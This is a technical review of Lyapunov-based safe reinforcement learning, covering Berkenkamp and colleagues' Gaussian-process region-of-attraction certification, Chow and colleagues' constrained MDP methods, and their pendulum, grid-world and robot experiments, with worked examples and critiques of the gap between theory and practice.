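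Because a computer cannot check this bound at infinitely many states, Berkenkamp and colleagues check it on a grid with spacing τ and require uₙ(x) < −Lτ, where L is a Lipschitz constant of dV/dt. The margin Lτ covers the change in dV/dt between a grid state and its surroundings. In each iteration, the method finds the largest sublevel set V(c) whose grid states all pass and adds to it a set S₀ that the designer knows to be safe. It then measures the dynamics at the state in this combined set where the model is most uncertain, and updates the Gaussian process. With probability at least 1 − δ, every combined set lies inside the true region of attraction.

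Besides the bound on g, the proof requires a bounded, Lipschitz continuous prior model, a given Lyapunov function V that is twice continuously differentiable, and an equilibrium shared by h and g. The agent must be able to measure both states and velocities.

The accompanying notebook *1d example* shows why the method needs S₀. The system is dx/dt = −0.25x + g(x), with V = x², and the kernel gives g(x) a standard deviation of 0.2|x|. At two standard deviations, g could be as large as 0.4x, which outweighs the stabilising term. The upper bound on dV/dt is then 2x(−0.25x + 0.4x) = 0.3x², which is never negative, so no state passes the test that V must decrease. The notebook therefore assumes that the states with |x| < 0.2 are safe and uses them as S₀, where the agent takes its first measurements.

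### Checking a discrete-time system on a grid

In discrete time the agent has to bound v(f(x, u)), the value of the Lyapunov function at the next state, and this is not linear in g. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues solved the problem with a Lipschitz constant L_v of v. If the next state lies within βₙσₙ₋₁ of the prediction, its value lies in the interval

v(μₙ₋₁(x, u)) ± L_vβₙσₙ₋₁(x, u).

The algorithm intersects this interval with those from earlier rounds, so the bounds never loosen. The resulting interval runs from lₙ(x, u) to uₙ(x, u).

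Next comes the step from the grid to all states. Let every state lie within τ of some grid state in the 1-norm, which adds up the distances along the coordinates. Moving from the grid state to a neighbour changes v(x) by at most L_vτ. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, the state and the action together move by at most (1 + L_π)τ, so the next state moves by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ and its value by at most L_vL_f(1 + L_π)τ. The drop in v can therefore differ between the two states by at most L_Δvτ, where

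L_Δv = L_vL_f(L_π + 1) + L_v.

Theorem 2 follows from this. It assumes that the prior model, its error and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, that v is given, and that the confidence intervals hold jointly with probability 1 − δ. If every grid state x in V(c) satisfies

uₙ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δvτ,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, v decreases at every state of V(c) except the origin, and V(c) is a region of attraction under π. (Strictly, one should also test the grid states just outside V(c) whose cells overlap it, which the theorem as stated does not require.)

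The cubic system x' = 0.5x + 0.5x³ with v = x² shows how conservative the test is. Its region of attraction is |x| < 1. On the interval from −1 to 1, v and the map both have slope at most 2, and there is no action to vary, so L_Δv = 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. Take x = 0.8, where v = 0.640, and suppose that the model predicts the true next state, 0.656, with an error bound of 0.1. The upper bound on v at the next state is then 0.656² + 2 × 0.1 = 0.630. To pass the test, this bound has to be below 0.640 − L_Δv τ, which is 0.634 for τ = 0.001 and 0.628 for τ = 0.002, so the state passes with the smaller τ and fails with the larger.

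Most of the loss comes from the Lipschitz bound on v. If the next state is at most 0.756, its value is at most 0.572, well below the 0.630 that the test uses. The test is easy to apply to any v, but it can reject states that are safe by a wide margin.

Every grid state in the sublevel set has to pass. The table gives the largest model error at which each listed state passes when τ = 0.001.

| State x | Actual drop in v | Largest model error that passes |
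|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | Fails even with no error |
| 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 0.210 | 0.102 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.007 |

With an error of 0.1 everywhere, only the states with |x| between about 0.64 and 0.81 would pass, so the agent could not certify any sublevel set. The model has to be most accurate near the equilibrium and near the edge of the region of attraction, where v falls least. The kernels in the pendulum experiments help near the equilibrium because they include a linear factor or term, so the uncertainty can grow with distance from it.

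### What happens near the origin?

For small x, v drops by about 0.75x², which exceeds the margin of 0.006 only if |x| is above roughly 0.09. Closer to the origin, the test fails even with a perfect model. A grid a hundred times finer would lower this limit to about 0.009. In every system, a test with a positive margin fails near the equilibrium, because v cannot fall at the equilibrium itself.

Both papers get around this by assuming that a small region around the origin is safe. In the 2017 paper, the designer supplies an initial policy π₀ that stabilises the system within a small set of states. For these states and the actions of π₀, the algorithm starts with an interval that already satisfies the test, namely everything below v(x) − L_Δvτ. Near the origin, however, this interval cannot contain the true value. At x = 0.05, the next value would have to be below 0.0025 − 0.006, which is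 negative, whereas v is never negative. The paper's claim that the true value always stays inside the interval with probability 1 − δ therefore fails there. The grid test still proves that v falls until the state reaches the initial set, but from there the guarantee depends on the assumption about π₀.

In the theory, the exemption applies only to the actions of π₀. Berkenkamp's code for the 2017 paper, *safe learning*, exempts states instead. Its documentation, *safe_learning.Lyapunov*, describes these states as "known to be safe a priori", and the verifier does not test them again when the policy changes. In the pendulum notebook, they are the states where a quadratic function from the initial linear controller is at most 0.5% of its largest value on the grid. This region extends about 7% of the way from the origin to the state with the largest value. But the neural network that later controls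 the pendulum need not take the initial controller's actions there, and the test does not show that the network stabilises the origin.

### Changing the policy and choosing where to measure

The 2017 algorithm starts from π₀ and the prior model. Each round goes as follows.

1. Gradient descent adjusts the policy to lower its predicted cost, with a penalty where v might not fall by enough.
2. The algorithm finds the largest cₙ for which every grid state in V(cₙ) passes the test under the new policy πₙ.
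3. It collects the state-action pairs in V(cₙ) with uₙ(x, u) ≤ cₙ. Even in the worst case, these lead to a next state that is still in V(cₙ).
4. Among these pairs it picks the one with the widest interval, uₙ − lₙ.
5. The agent goes to that state, takes that action and measures the next state.
6. The measurement goes into the Gaussian process, which narrows the intervals for the next round.

The agent can stay safe even if a policy update fails, because the algorithm computes the region of attraction after the update and the agent can go back to the previous policy if the region has shrunk. The size of the region it can certify also depends on the shape of the Lyapunov function v, which Richards and colleagues later made adjustable with a neural network.

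An exploratory action can raise v as long as it leaves the system in V(cₙ), because πₙ can bring it back from there. This is more permissive than Perkins and Barto's rule that every available action must lower the Lyapunov function. For example, suppose the agent controls the cubic system with an added action u, has certified |x| ≤ 0.8, and knows the dynamics exactly. At x = 0.3, the actions that lower v lie between −0.46 and 0.14. The actions that keep the state inside the certified set lie between −0.96 and 0.64, an interval more than two and a half times as wide. But the agent has to stop exploring and switch to πₙ when it gets close to the boundary.

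Step 5 can be difficult because the backup policy drives the system towards the origin, while the most informative state may be close to the boundary. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume the agent can reach any state in V(cₙ), and that unreachable states limit any safe exploration in practice. Their pendulum code avoids this problem by evaluating the true equations directly at the chosen state-action pair, without simulating how the pendulum gets there. The experiment therefore tests whether the chosen actions are safe, but not whether a physical pendulum could reach the states where it would take them.

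### What the exploration theorems add

Theorem 3 concerns an idealised version of the policy update, which searches over all policies with Lipschitz constant L_π for the one with the largest certifiable sublevel set. Under the assumptions of Theorem 2,

V(cₙ) ⊆ R(πₙ) for all n > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where R(πₙ) is the true region of attraction under πₙ. The estimate can be too small, but with high probability it never includes a state from which the system would fail to recover.

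A method could satisfy this and never learn anything. Theorem 4 rules that out for a variant of the algorithm that enlarges the safe set slowly, using Lipschitz constants to extend what it knows from each pair to its neighbours. The theorem adds several assumptions: the RKHS norm of g is at most B_g, the noise is sub-Gaussian, the actions available for exploration form a finite grid, and the agent can reach every pair it selects. It compares the agent with an oracle that starts from the same safe set S₀ and knows v(f(x, u)) up to an accuracy ε wherever it can safely go. Let R̄_ε(S₀) be all the pairs that the oracle could eventually certify. With probability at least 1 − δ,

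- V(cₙ) ⊆ R(πₙ) for all n;
- f(x, u) ∈ R(πₙ) for every pair (x, u) in the agent's safe set Sₙ;
- after a finite number n* of measurements, R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Sₙ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

So the agent eventually explores at least as much as an oracle with accuracy ε, and never more than one with perfect accuracy. The perfect oracle's region, R̄₀(S₀), can still be smaller than the true region of attraction, because it depends on the given Lyapunov function v, the margin and the Lipschitz constants.

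The number n* is the smallest n for which

n/(βₙ²γₙ) ≥ Cq(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)L_v²/ε²,

where q is the dimension of the state, |R̄₀(S₀)| counts grid pairs and C = 8/log(1 + s⁻²). (The 2017 paper prints L_v² in the denominator. That would mean that a steeper v needs less data, although it makes the intervals wider. The corresponding formula from 2016 has its constant in the numerator, so this looks like a slip.) The count of grid pairs appears because, in the worst case, each reduction of the uncertainty to ε adds a single new pair to the safe set.

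This makes n* enormous. For a one-dimensional problem with 1,000 grid pairs, L_v = 2, ε = 0.1 and s = 0.01, and with β held constant at 2 and γ at 10, the theorem requires about 14 million measurements. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the algorithm reached the largest safe set after 30 measurements. The theorem proves that exploration does not get stuck forever, but it is not a guide to how long exploration takes.

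### How fast does the grid grow?

The agent can collect data efficiently and still be unable to check the result. Suppose the states fill the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. In a square grid with spacing a, the point farthest from the grid is the centre of a cell, at a distance of da/2 in the 1-norm. For this to be at most τ, the spacing can be at most 2τ/d, which takes d/τ points along each axis and (d/τ)ᵈ in total. With τ = 0.001 the counts are:

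| Dimension of the state | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁶ |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |

A pendulum has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and mounting it on a cart adds two more. Checking the four-dimensional grid once would take about eight years at a million grid points per second, and the algorithm repeats the check in every round.

A steep policy makes the problem worse because L_Δv grows with L_π. With L_v = L_f = 2, raising L_π from 0 to 10 raises L_Δv from 6 to 46. Keeping the same margin then requires a grid almost eight times finer along each axis, with about 60 times as many points in two dimensions and 3,500 times as many in four. For a neural network policy, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a conservative estimate of L_π, so the grid has to be finer than the network's real slope would require.

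Using local Lipschitz constants helps. Near the origin v = x² is almost flat, so a margin based on its local slope is much smaller than 0.006. In the cubic example with a perfect model, this reduces the zone where the test fails from |x| < 0.09 to roughly |x| < 0.005. Cells can also be larger where v decreases a lot. At x = 0.73 in the cubic system, v drops by about 0.22, so with a perfect model a cell there could have a radius of 0.036 instead of 0.001. However, the number of cells needed to cover a volume still grows exponentially with the dimension. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid with cells of varying size for larger systems, and their code includes one as an option. They also point out that the check does not have to run in real time, because the agent can keep using its last certified policy until the check finishes.

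### The pendulum experiments

Both papers test their methods on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to balance upright. In the 2016 paper, the pendulum weighed 0.15 kg, and the motor could not recover it from angles beyond 30°. The designer's model was linear, ignored friction and assumed a mass of only 0.10 kg. Berkenkamp and colleagues derived an LQR controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function from this model and kept both fixed. The initial safe set contained the states within 5° of upright with an angular velocity of at most 10° per second.

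Using the wrong model on its own would have been dangerous, because the safe region computed from it included states from which the real pendulum would fall. The same motor could hold a 0.10 kg pendulum at angles up to about 49°, so the model made the motor look stronger than it was. After 100 measurements, the region computed with the Gaussian process lay inside the true one. It was still smaller partly because of the margin Lτ, which more data cannot reduce. The notebook *inverted pendulum* uses τ = 0.002 in rescaled coordinates, which gives a grid of 250,000 states. The estimated time for all 100 updates is roughly a minute on a laptop.

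The 2017 experiment again used a linear model with too little mass and no friction, but the policy was now a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The agent made 50 measurements. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' notebook, these come in five batches of ten, with 200 steps of policy optimisation after each batch. The agent's exploratory actions differed from its current policy's by at most 2% of the torque limit. The certified region grew well beyond the initial one and stayed inside the true region of attraction of the final policy. The final policy also controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot these results for a single system and do not report what fraction of the true region the agent certified.

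The experiments are less strict than the theorems in several ways, most importantly in using narrower intervals. The 2016 theory multiplies the standard deviation by √βₙ, where βₙ = 2B_g + 300γₙ log³(n/δ). With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, √βₙ would be about 363 even if γₙ were 1 and B_g were zero, but the experiment used 2. Intervals 180 times wider would probably have left the agent unable to certify anything beyond its initial set. The 2017 formula is much less extreme, but that experiment also replaced it with a fixed β of 2.

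Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that with β = 2 the decrease condition holds with high probability at each state, but not at all states jointly. A Gaussian variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, so if a region contained 20 states with independent errors, the probability that all 20 intervals were correct would be only 39%. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, which raises this probability, and v may still fall when an error is slightly outside its interval, because the other steps of the test are conservative. But the certificate covers every state in the region, and the experiments do not establish the probability that it holds.

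The margin is also less well justified in practice. The 2017 notebook computes the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics by linearising the true system, which a real agent would not know. It also uses the largest entry of the linearised matrix, but a bound in the 1-norm requires the largest column sum, which can be greater. Using local Lipschitz constants is not a problem, as long as each is valid throughout its cell.

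Finally, the practical algorithm loses the full guarantee of Theorem 4 because it optimises the policy only approximately and relies on the Gaussian process to generalise to new states, whereas the proof uses Lipschitz constants to extend the safe set. The safety guarantee would still hold if the intervals and constants were valid.

### Can the error bounds be trusted?

Even with the theoretical β, the guarantee requires B_g to be at least as large as the RKHS norm of g, which an agent cannot measure. Noise-free measurements can show that B_g is too small, because the smallest-norm function that fits them has a norm no larger than that of g. If that function's norm exceeds B_g, so does the norm of g. But no finite set of measurements can show that B_g is large enough, because g might have a narrow spike between them. A designer has to justify B_g from knowledge of the physical system, and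 it is hard to translate facts about masses and friction into a bound on a norm defined by a kernel.

Removing the probabilities does not remove this problem. Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024), in *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, describe a deterministic version of the kernel bound. If a component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most M, and f̂ is the smoothest function through the noise-free data, then the true value at x differs from f̂(x) by at most

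P(x)√(M² − ‖f̂‖²).

The factor P(x) is the standard deviation that a Gaussian process would give without noise. The multiplier no longer contains δ, and the bound always holds if M is correct. If M is too small, the bound can fail at any state between the measurements, as before.

For their own method, Tacchi and colleagues make the simpler assumption that a Lipschitz constant M is known for the dynamics dx/dt = f(x). This assumption can also be wrong, but an engineer can more easily relate it to physical limits. The method uses a fixed set of measurements, so the agent does not explore. It divides the state space into polytopes and looks for a Lyapunov function that is linear on each one and decreases for every system consistent with the data and M.

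One of their examples shows how to combine measurements. Let f(0) = −0.4, f(0.3) = −0.5 and f(1) = −0.6, with M = 1, and suppose f must be negative on the whole interval from 0 to 1. The measurement at 0.3 implies that f(x) ≤ −0.5 + |x − 0.3|, which is positive at x = 1. The measurement at 1 implies that f(x) ≤ −0.6 + |x − 1|, which is positive at x = 0. None of the three measurements is enough alone. But any weighted average of upper bounds is also an upper bound, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the measurements at 0.3 and 1 give a bound of at most −0.02 on the whole interval. Tacchi and colleagues use convex optimisation to find such weights for each polytope at the same time as the Lyapunov function. Because the conditions need checking only at the corners of the polytopes, the measurements do not have to lie on a grid. The number of polytopes can still become large in high dimensions.

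The method also gives a simple necessary condition on the data. A measurement fᵢ at xᵢ rules out a second equilibrium only within a distance ‖fᵢ‖/M of xᵢ, and these balls must together cover the region that the agent wants to certify. For dx/dt = −x with M = 2, a measurement at xᵢ > 0 covers the states between 0.5xᵢ and 1.5xᵢ. Five measurements on each side of the origin can cover all states from |x| = 0.01 to |x| = 1, but no finite number covers all the states down to zero. Tacchi and colleagues therefore have to assume a known safe set around the origin, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did.

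When the unknown system is linear, a handful of measurements can replace the statistical bound. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) considers an agent that chooses where to start each trajectory and must keep the state in a given safe region for T steps under every system that could still be the true one. The state does not have to converge. A linear system with n state variables is determined by what it does to n independent states. A one-step trajectory shows what it does to one of them, so the agent needs at most n trajectories. With T = 2, half as many (rounded up) generically suffice, and with an unlimited horizon a single trajectory does. For T = 1, the algorithm uses linear programming and either learns the dynamics safely or proves that doing so is impossible. Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm cannot prove this impossibility. When its safe region stops growing, the designer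 does not know whether the system is unstable beyond it or whether the grid, the Lyapunov function or the assumed bounds are too coarse to show that it is stable.

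## What does a Lyapunov constraint on policy updates guarantee?

The agents described so far used Lyapunov functions to reach a goal or to stay where they could recover. In 2018 Chow and colleagues used Lyapunov functions instead to keep an expected cumulative cost under a limit while the policy changes. Their guarantee does not involve an equilibrium, so a robot that never reaches its goal can satisfy it as long as it does little damage on average. As in control theory, the Lyapunov function turns a property of whole trajectories into a condition on single steps.

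### One limit for many states

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the agent incurs a safety cost d(x) ≥ 0 in each state x, in addition to the ordinary cost. For example, d(x) might be 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. Episodes start in a state x₀ and end in a terminal state after at most T̄ steps. Let C_π(x) and D_π(x) be the expected totals of the ordinary and the safety cost from x onward under the policy π. The agent has to minimise C_π(x₀) subject to D_π(x₀) ≤ d₀, where d₀ is the limit on the expected total safety cost.

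Dynamic programming finds good policies by choosing the best action in each state separately. The limit d₀ prevents this, because whether the agent can take a risk in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the risks it takes in all the others. If the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states and actions, a linear programme over the expected number of visits to each state-action pair gives the optimal policy. But the programme takes a lot of computation when the problem is large, and it is unclear how to use it when the agent has to learn the dynamics.

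A CMDP can also limit a probability. Suppose the safety cost is 1 when the agent first enters a hazardous region and 0 at all other times. Its expected total is the probability of ever entering the region, so d₀ = 0.01 allows entry in at most 1% of runs. The state has to record whether the agent has already entered it. For other safety costs, Markov's inequality gives a weaker bound on single runs. For example, if the expected damage is at most 5, the probability of damage of 50 or more is at most 10%.

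### A Lyapunov function built from a safe policy

The method starts from a baseline policy π_B that already satisfies the limit. Chow and colleagues call L a Lyapunov function if it is never negative, is zero at the terminal state, satisfies L(x₀) ≤ d₀, and

d(x) + E[L(x') | x, π_B] ≤ L(x) for every other state x.

One can think of L(x) as a budget for the safety cost from x onward. It must be at least the safety cost at x plus the expected value of L at the next state. Where d(x) = 0, L need not decrease, so it can stay constant along a trajectory that makes no progress.

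Now take any policy π that satisfies the same inequality with π in place of π_B. Averaging over the states that π visits at step t gives

E[L(xₜ₊₁)] ≤ E[L(xₜ)] − E[d(xₜ)].

Add these inequalities from the first step to the last. The intermediate values of L cancel and the final one is zero, which leaves

D_π(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

So a policy that meets the local condition in every state also stays within the global limit, and the agent can again choose its actions separately in each state. In Perkins and Barto's method, a designer restricted the actions with a hand-made function. Here the function comes from the baseline policy, and the constraint applies to the probabilities of the actions.

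### How to spend the slack

The simplest choice for L is D_{π_B}, the baseline's own expected safety cost, which satisfies the condition with equality. But the policies it allows can never have a higher expected safety cost than the baseline from any state. If the limit is 5 and the baseline costs 3, the remaining 2 goes unused. Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to each step and let L(x) be the expected total of d + ε from x onward under the baseline. The condition on a new policy becomes

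Σₐ (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε(x),

where Q_L(x, a) is the expected total of d + ε if the agent takes action a in x and follows the baseline afterwards. The auxiliary cost ε(x) is thus the amount by which the new policy may exceed the baseline's spending at x.

A larger ε allows more policies, so the optimal one is more likely to be among them. A linear programme therefore maximises the sum of ε(x) over all states, while keeping the expected total of ε along the baseline's trajectories at or below the slack, d₀ − D_{π_B}(x₀). The sum is largest when all the slack goes to the state that the baseline visits least. With a slack of 2 and a least-visited state that the baseline reaches once in a hundred episodes, ε is 200 there and zero everywhere else. If the baseline never visits some state, the programme has no finite maximum.

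Spreading the slack evenly avoids this. A constant ε can be at most the slack divided by the baseline's expected episode length. With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 3 and an expected length of 20 steps, that gives ε = (5 − 3)/20 = 0.1. Suppose that in some state the baseline takes a risky action with probability 0.1 and a safe one otherwise, and Q_L is 1.0 higher for the risky action. If p is the new probability of the risky action, the constraint is (p − 0.1) × 1.0 ≤ 0.1, so p can rise to 0.2.

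Q_L also includes 0.1 for each remaining step. If the risky action adds 1.0 to the expected damage but shortens the rest of the episode by five steps, Q_L is only 0.5 higher and p may rise to 0.3. The guarantee requires this per-step term because, without it, a policy that took 30 steps could add an extra 0.1 at each step and reach a total of 6.

### When is the optimal policy still available?

Safety does not depend on how the slack is distributed, but optimality does. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable ε would make L equal to D_{π*}, the safety cost of an optimal policy π*. This ε is

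ε(x) = Σₐ (π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x)) E[D_{π*}(x') | x, a].

(They print the difference with the opposite sign, which does not affect what follows.) Since nobody knows π* in advance, they use an upper bound on the size of ε,

ε*(x) = 2T̄D_max TV(x),

where D_max is the largest safety cost of a single step. TV(x) is the total variation distance between the two policies at x, or half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Let D̄ be the highest expected safety cost that any policy can have from any state. The closeness assumption is that in every state ε*(x) is no larger than either of the following:

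- (d₀ − D_{π_B}(x₀))/T̄;
- D_max(T̄D_max − D̄)/(T̄D_max + D̄).

If it holds, the Lyapunov function built from ε* allows an optimal policy, and dynamic programming over the allowed policies solves the CMDP.

The assumption is extremely strict. In Chow and colleagues' grid-world experiments, T̄ = 200, D_max = 1 and d₀ = 5. Even for a baseline that does no damage, the requirement is 400 × TV(x) ≤ 5/200, so the baseline and optimal policies can differ by at most 0.00625 percentage points of probability in any state. The assumption fails if the baseline always moves up in even one state where the optimal policy always moves right. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Chow and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify. Their algorithms instead use the ε from the linear programme, which preserves the safety guarantee but not the optimality guarantee.

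### Repeated updates

Safe policy iteration repeats the construction. It computes L and the expected ordinary cost for the current policy, then finds the allowed action probabilities that minimise the ordinary cost in each state. The resulting policy becomes the next baseline. If the initial policy stays within the limit, so does every later one, and the ordinary cost never rises. Safe value iteration updates the cost estimates one step at a time instead of fully evaluating each policy. Chow and colleagues prove that it also stays within the limit and converges.

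The sequence can still get stuck at a poor policy. Suppose an episode passes through two states, A and B, and the agent can take a risk in each that adds 1 to the expected damage. The risk saves 10 units of fuel in A and 1 unit in B. The limit on expected damage is 1, and the baseline takes no risks. A constant ε is then 0.5, so the update takes each risk with probability 0.5, which saves 5.5 units of fuel and brings the expected damage to the limit. From then on ε = 0, so the agent cannot take more risk in A in exchange for less in B. The optimal policy always takes the risk in A and never in B, which saves 10 units.

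The standard alternative, the Lagrangian method, can make this exchange. It adds the safety cost, weighted by a multiplier λ, to the ordinary cost and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit. In the example, any λ between 1 and 10 gives the optimal policy. But while λ is below 1, the agent takes both risks and does twice the permitted damage. The method is safe only once λ has settled, so a learner that starts with a small λ has to run unsafe policies first.

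### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested both approaches on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent loses 1 unit of reward per move and gains 1,000 at the destination, and each step on an obstacle has a safety cost of 1. With probability 0.05, a move goes to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. When the algorithms knew the dynamics, safe policy iteration stayed within the safety limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 0.5. Safe value iteration also stayed within the limit, but numerical instability worsened its performance as the obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit at high densities.

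Two older methods that replace the limit with a stricter one were safe, but they hardly improved on the initial policy. One of them caps the expected safety cost of each step at d₀/T̄, which here is 5/200 = 0.025. An agent under this rule can almost never cross an obstacle on purpose, although the actual limit allows five crossings. The Lyapunov constraint is looser because it restricts only the increase in safety cost over the baseline policy.

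On a larger 60 × 60 grid, the exact linear programme took more than 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (60 iterations of about 25 seconds each), and safe value iteration took about 5,000 seconds.

When the dynamics are unknown, neural networks replace the exact calculations. One network estimates the future ordinary cost, another the future safety cost, and a third the remaining length of the episode. The algorithm combines the last two estimates into Q_L. It then computes the best allowed action probabilities at a sample of states and trains a policy network to imitate them. Safe DQN estimates costs as Q-learning does, but considers only the allowed actions, while safe DPI estimates the costs of the current policy.

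The proof no longer applies exactly to these versions. Suppose the limit is 5 and the networks estimate the baseline's safety cost at 3 when it is really 3.5. The calculated slack is then 2 instead of 1.5, and the new policy's safety cost may reach 5.5. If the networks also underestimate the added safety cost by 0.05 at every step, 20 steps can add another 1. The policy network adds further error because it only approximates the probabilities that satisfied the constraint.

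These errors did little harm in the experiments. The agents learned with limits of 1 and 5, and observed either their position or an image of the grid. They started from randomised policies, so the guarantee did not cover the beginning of training. But Chow and colleagues report that once either algorithm had found a safe policy, all later ones were safe. The Lagrangian agents often received lower rewards and were more likely to exceed the limit during training, even with multipliers chosen by extensive search.

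### Continuous actions

A robot that sets its motor torques has infinitely many states and actions, so an algorithm cannot solve a small linear programme for each state. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy network directly. They used DDPG, which can reuse data from earlier policies, and PPO, which needs fresh data and penalises large changes to the policy.

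Both costs are now discounted, and the constant auxiliary cost becomes (1 − γ)(d₀ − D_{π_B}(x₀)). With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 2, it is again 0.1. The effective episode length, 1/(1 − γ), is the same for every policy, so the agent no longer has to estimate how long episodes last.

**Parameter projection** restricts the change in the policy parameters θ. It replaces the constraint in each state with a linear approximation around the current parameters. That still leaves infinitely many constraints, one for each state, so the algorithm enforces only their average over sampled states. The result is the same constraint as in CPO, an earlier algorithm that *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) derived without Lyapunov functions.

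Averaging weakens the guarantee because a new policy also changes which states the agent visits. Suppose the baseline spends 90% of its (discounted) time in state A and 10% in state B, and a new policy incurs no extra cost in A but 1.0 extra in B. The average extra cost under the baseline's visits is 0.1, which the averaged constraint allows. If the new policy spends half its time in B, the actual average is 0.5, and the expected safety cost rises from 3 to 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 13, far above the limit of 5. The original constraint would have rejected this policy because it exceeds the allowance in B. CPO relies on keeping each update small, so that the agent visits nearly the same states as before. Achiam and colleagues prove that an idealised update satisfies the constraints, and describe their practical algorithm as doing so approximately.

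**Action projection** keeps a separate constraint in each state. The policy network proposes an action u, and a final "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action a that satisfies

gᵀ(a − π_B(x)) ≤ ε,

where g is the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, taken at the baseline's action π_B(x). When u breaks the constraint, the solution is

a = u − g(gᵀ(u − π_B(x)) − ε)/(gᵀg).

For example, if the baseline's action is 0.2, the proposal is 0.8, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the layer lowers the action to 0.4. Chow and colleagues print a plus sign before this correction, which would push the action further into the forbidden region. Because the layer is part of the network, the algorithm can train the policy through it.

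The layer assumes that Q_L is linear in the action. If Q_L also contained the term (a − 0.2)², the action 0.4 would raise it by 0.14 rather than 0.1, and the agent would exceed its allowance. A learned Q_L also has approximation errors. Unlike Berkenkamp and colleagues' test on a grid of states, the layer has no margin for either type of error. Chow and colleagues therefore included an optional emergency rule. When a policy exceeds the limit, the next update only lowers the safety cost, without trying to improve task performance. They also suggest aiming for a limit somewhat below d₀.

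### Simulated robots

The experiments used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten runs per algorithm.

| Task | What adds 1 to the safety cost | Steps per episode | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | A step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | A step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Hitting a bomb | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | Hitting a bomb | At most 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

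These limits allow frequent violations of the underlying rule. The cheetah is allowed to run too fast a quarter of the time. Ant-Gather starts with only eight bombs, so a limit of ten never constrains the ant unless it can hit the same bomb twice.

The Lyapunov agents' safety cost soon settled below the limit, while the Lagrangian agents' safety cost kept crossing it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and exceeded the limit less. In Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian agent earned much higher rewards than the Lyapunov agents but exceeded the limit more often. With PPO, the two approaches performed about equally well on that task. In the other tasks, the Lagrangian agent either earned less than one of the Lyapunov agents or exceeded the limit during training when the Lyapunov agents did not.

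The comparison with CPO is weaker than it looks because Chow and colleagues did not run the original algorithm. They used their own parameter projection with PPO instead, which omits CPO's line search, the step that shortens an update until the estimated safety cost is acceptable. They also tried many settings for every algorithm, including whether to use the emergency rule, and reported the ones with the best reward and constraint satisfaction. An engineer training on a physical robot could not discard the unsafe runs.

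### A robot in an office

In the navigation experiment, a wheeled robot used a laser scanner with 64 readings to drive to a goal 5 to 10 metres away. The safety cost grew with the robot's speed during collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. The agents trained in a simulated building of 22 by 18 metres. The Lyapunov agents reached the goal within the collision budget more often than the other agents, both there and in a building of 60 by 47 metres with goals up to 15 metres away.

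However, every algorithm finished training with a safety cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to function approximation errors, the randomness of the task and an overly strict limit. The Lyapunov method reduced collisions here, but the theorem's safety guarantee did not hold in practice.

They then ran a policy with action projection on a real Fetch robot, which drove about 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around. It avoided both people and fixed obstacles, though it wobbled, which it had not done in simulation. When it could not find a clear path, it sometimes stayed where it was, which a limit on expected collisions permits. They did not compare the policy with another algorithm on the real robot, so we can't tell from the trial how much the Lyapunov constraint contributed.

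### Comparisons since then

Most later work on safe reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics uses Lagrangian methods, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). It points out that methods with formal guarantees often rest on restrictive assumptions, such as a feasible initial policy. Chow and colleagues' method also needs a feasible initial policy. They suggest starting from one that minimises the safety cost, but an agent that doesn't know the dynamics would have to learn that policy first, without the guarantee.

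In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran twelve algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. The cost limit was 25 in every run. Their algorithm, CSPO, is a Lagrangian method with a correction that depends on how sharply the safety cost changes with the policy. The table compares CSPO with CPO and with PPO-Lag, the standard Lagrangian version of PPO, on seven of the tasks. Each entry gives the reward, then the safety cost, both averaged over the end of training.

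| Task | CPO | PPO-Lag | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 / 28.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
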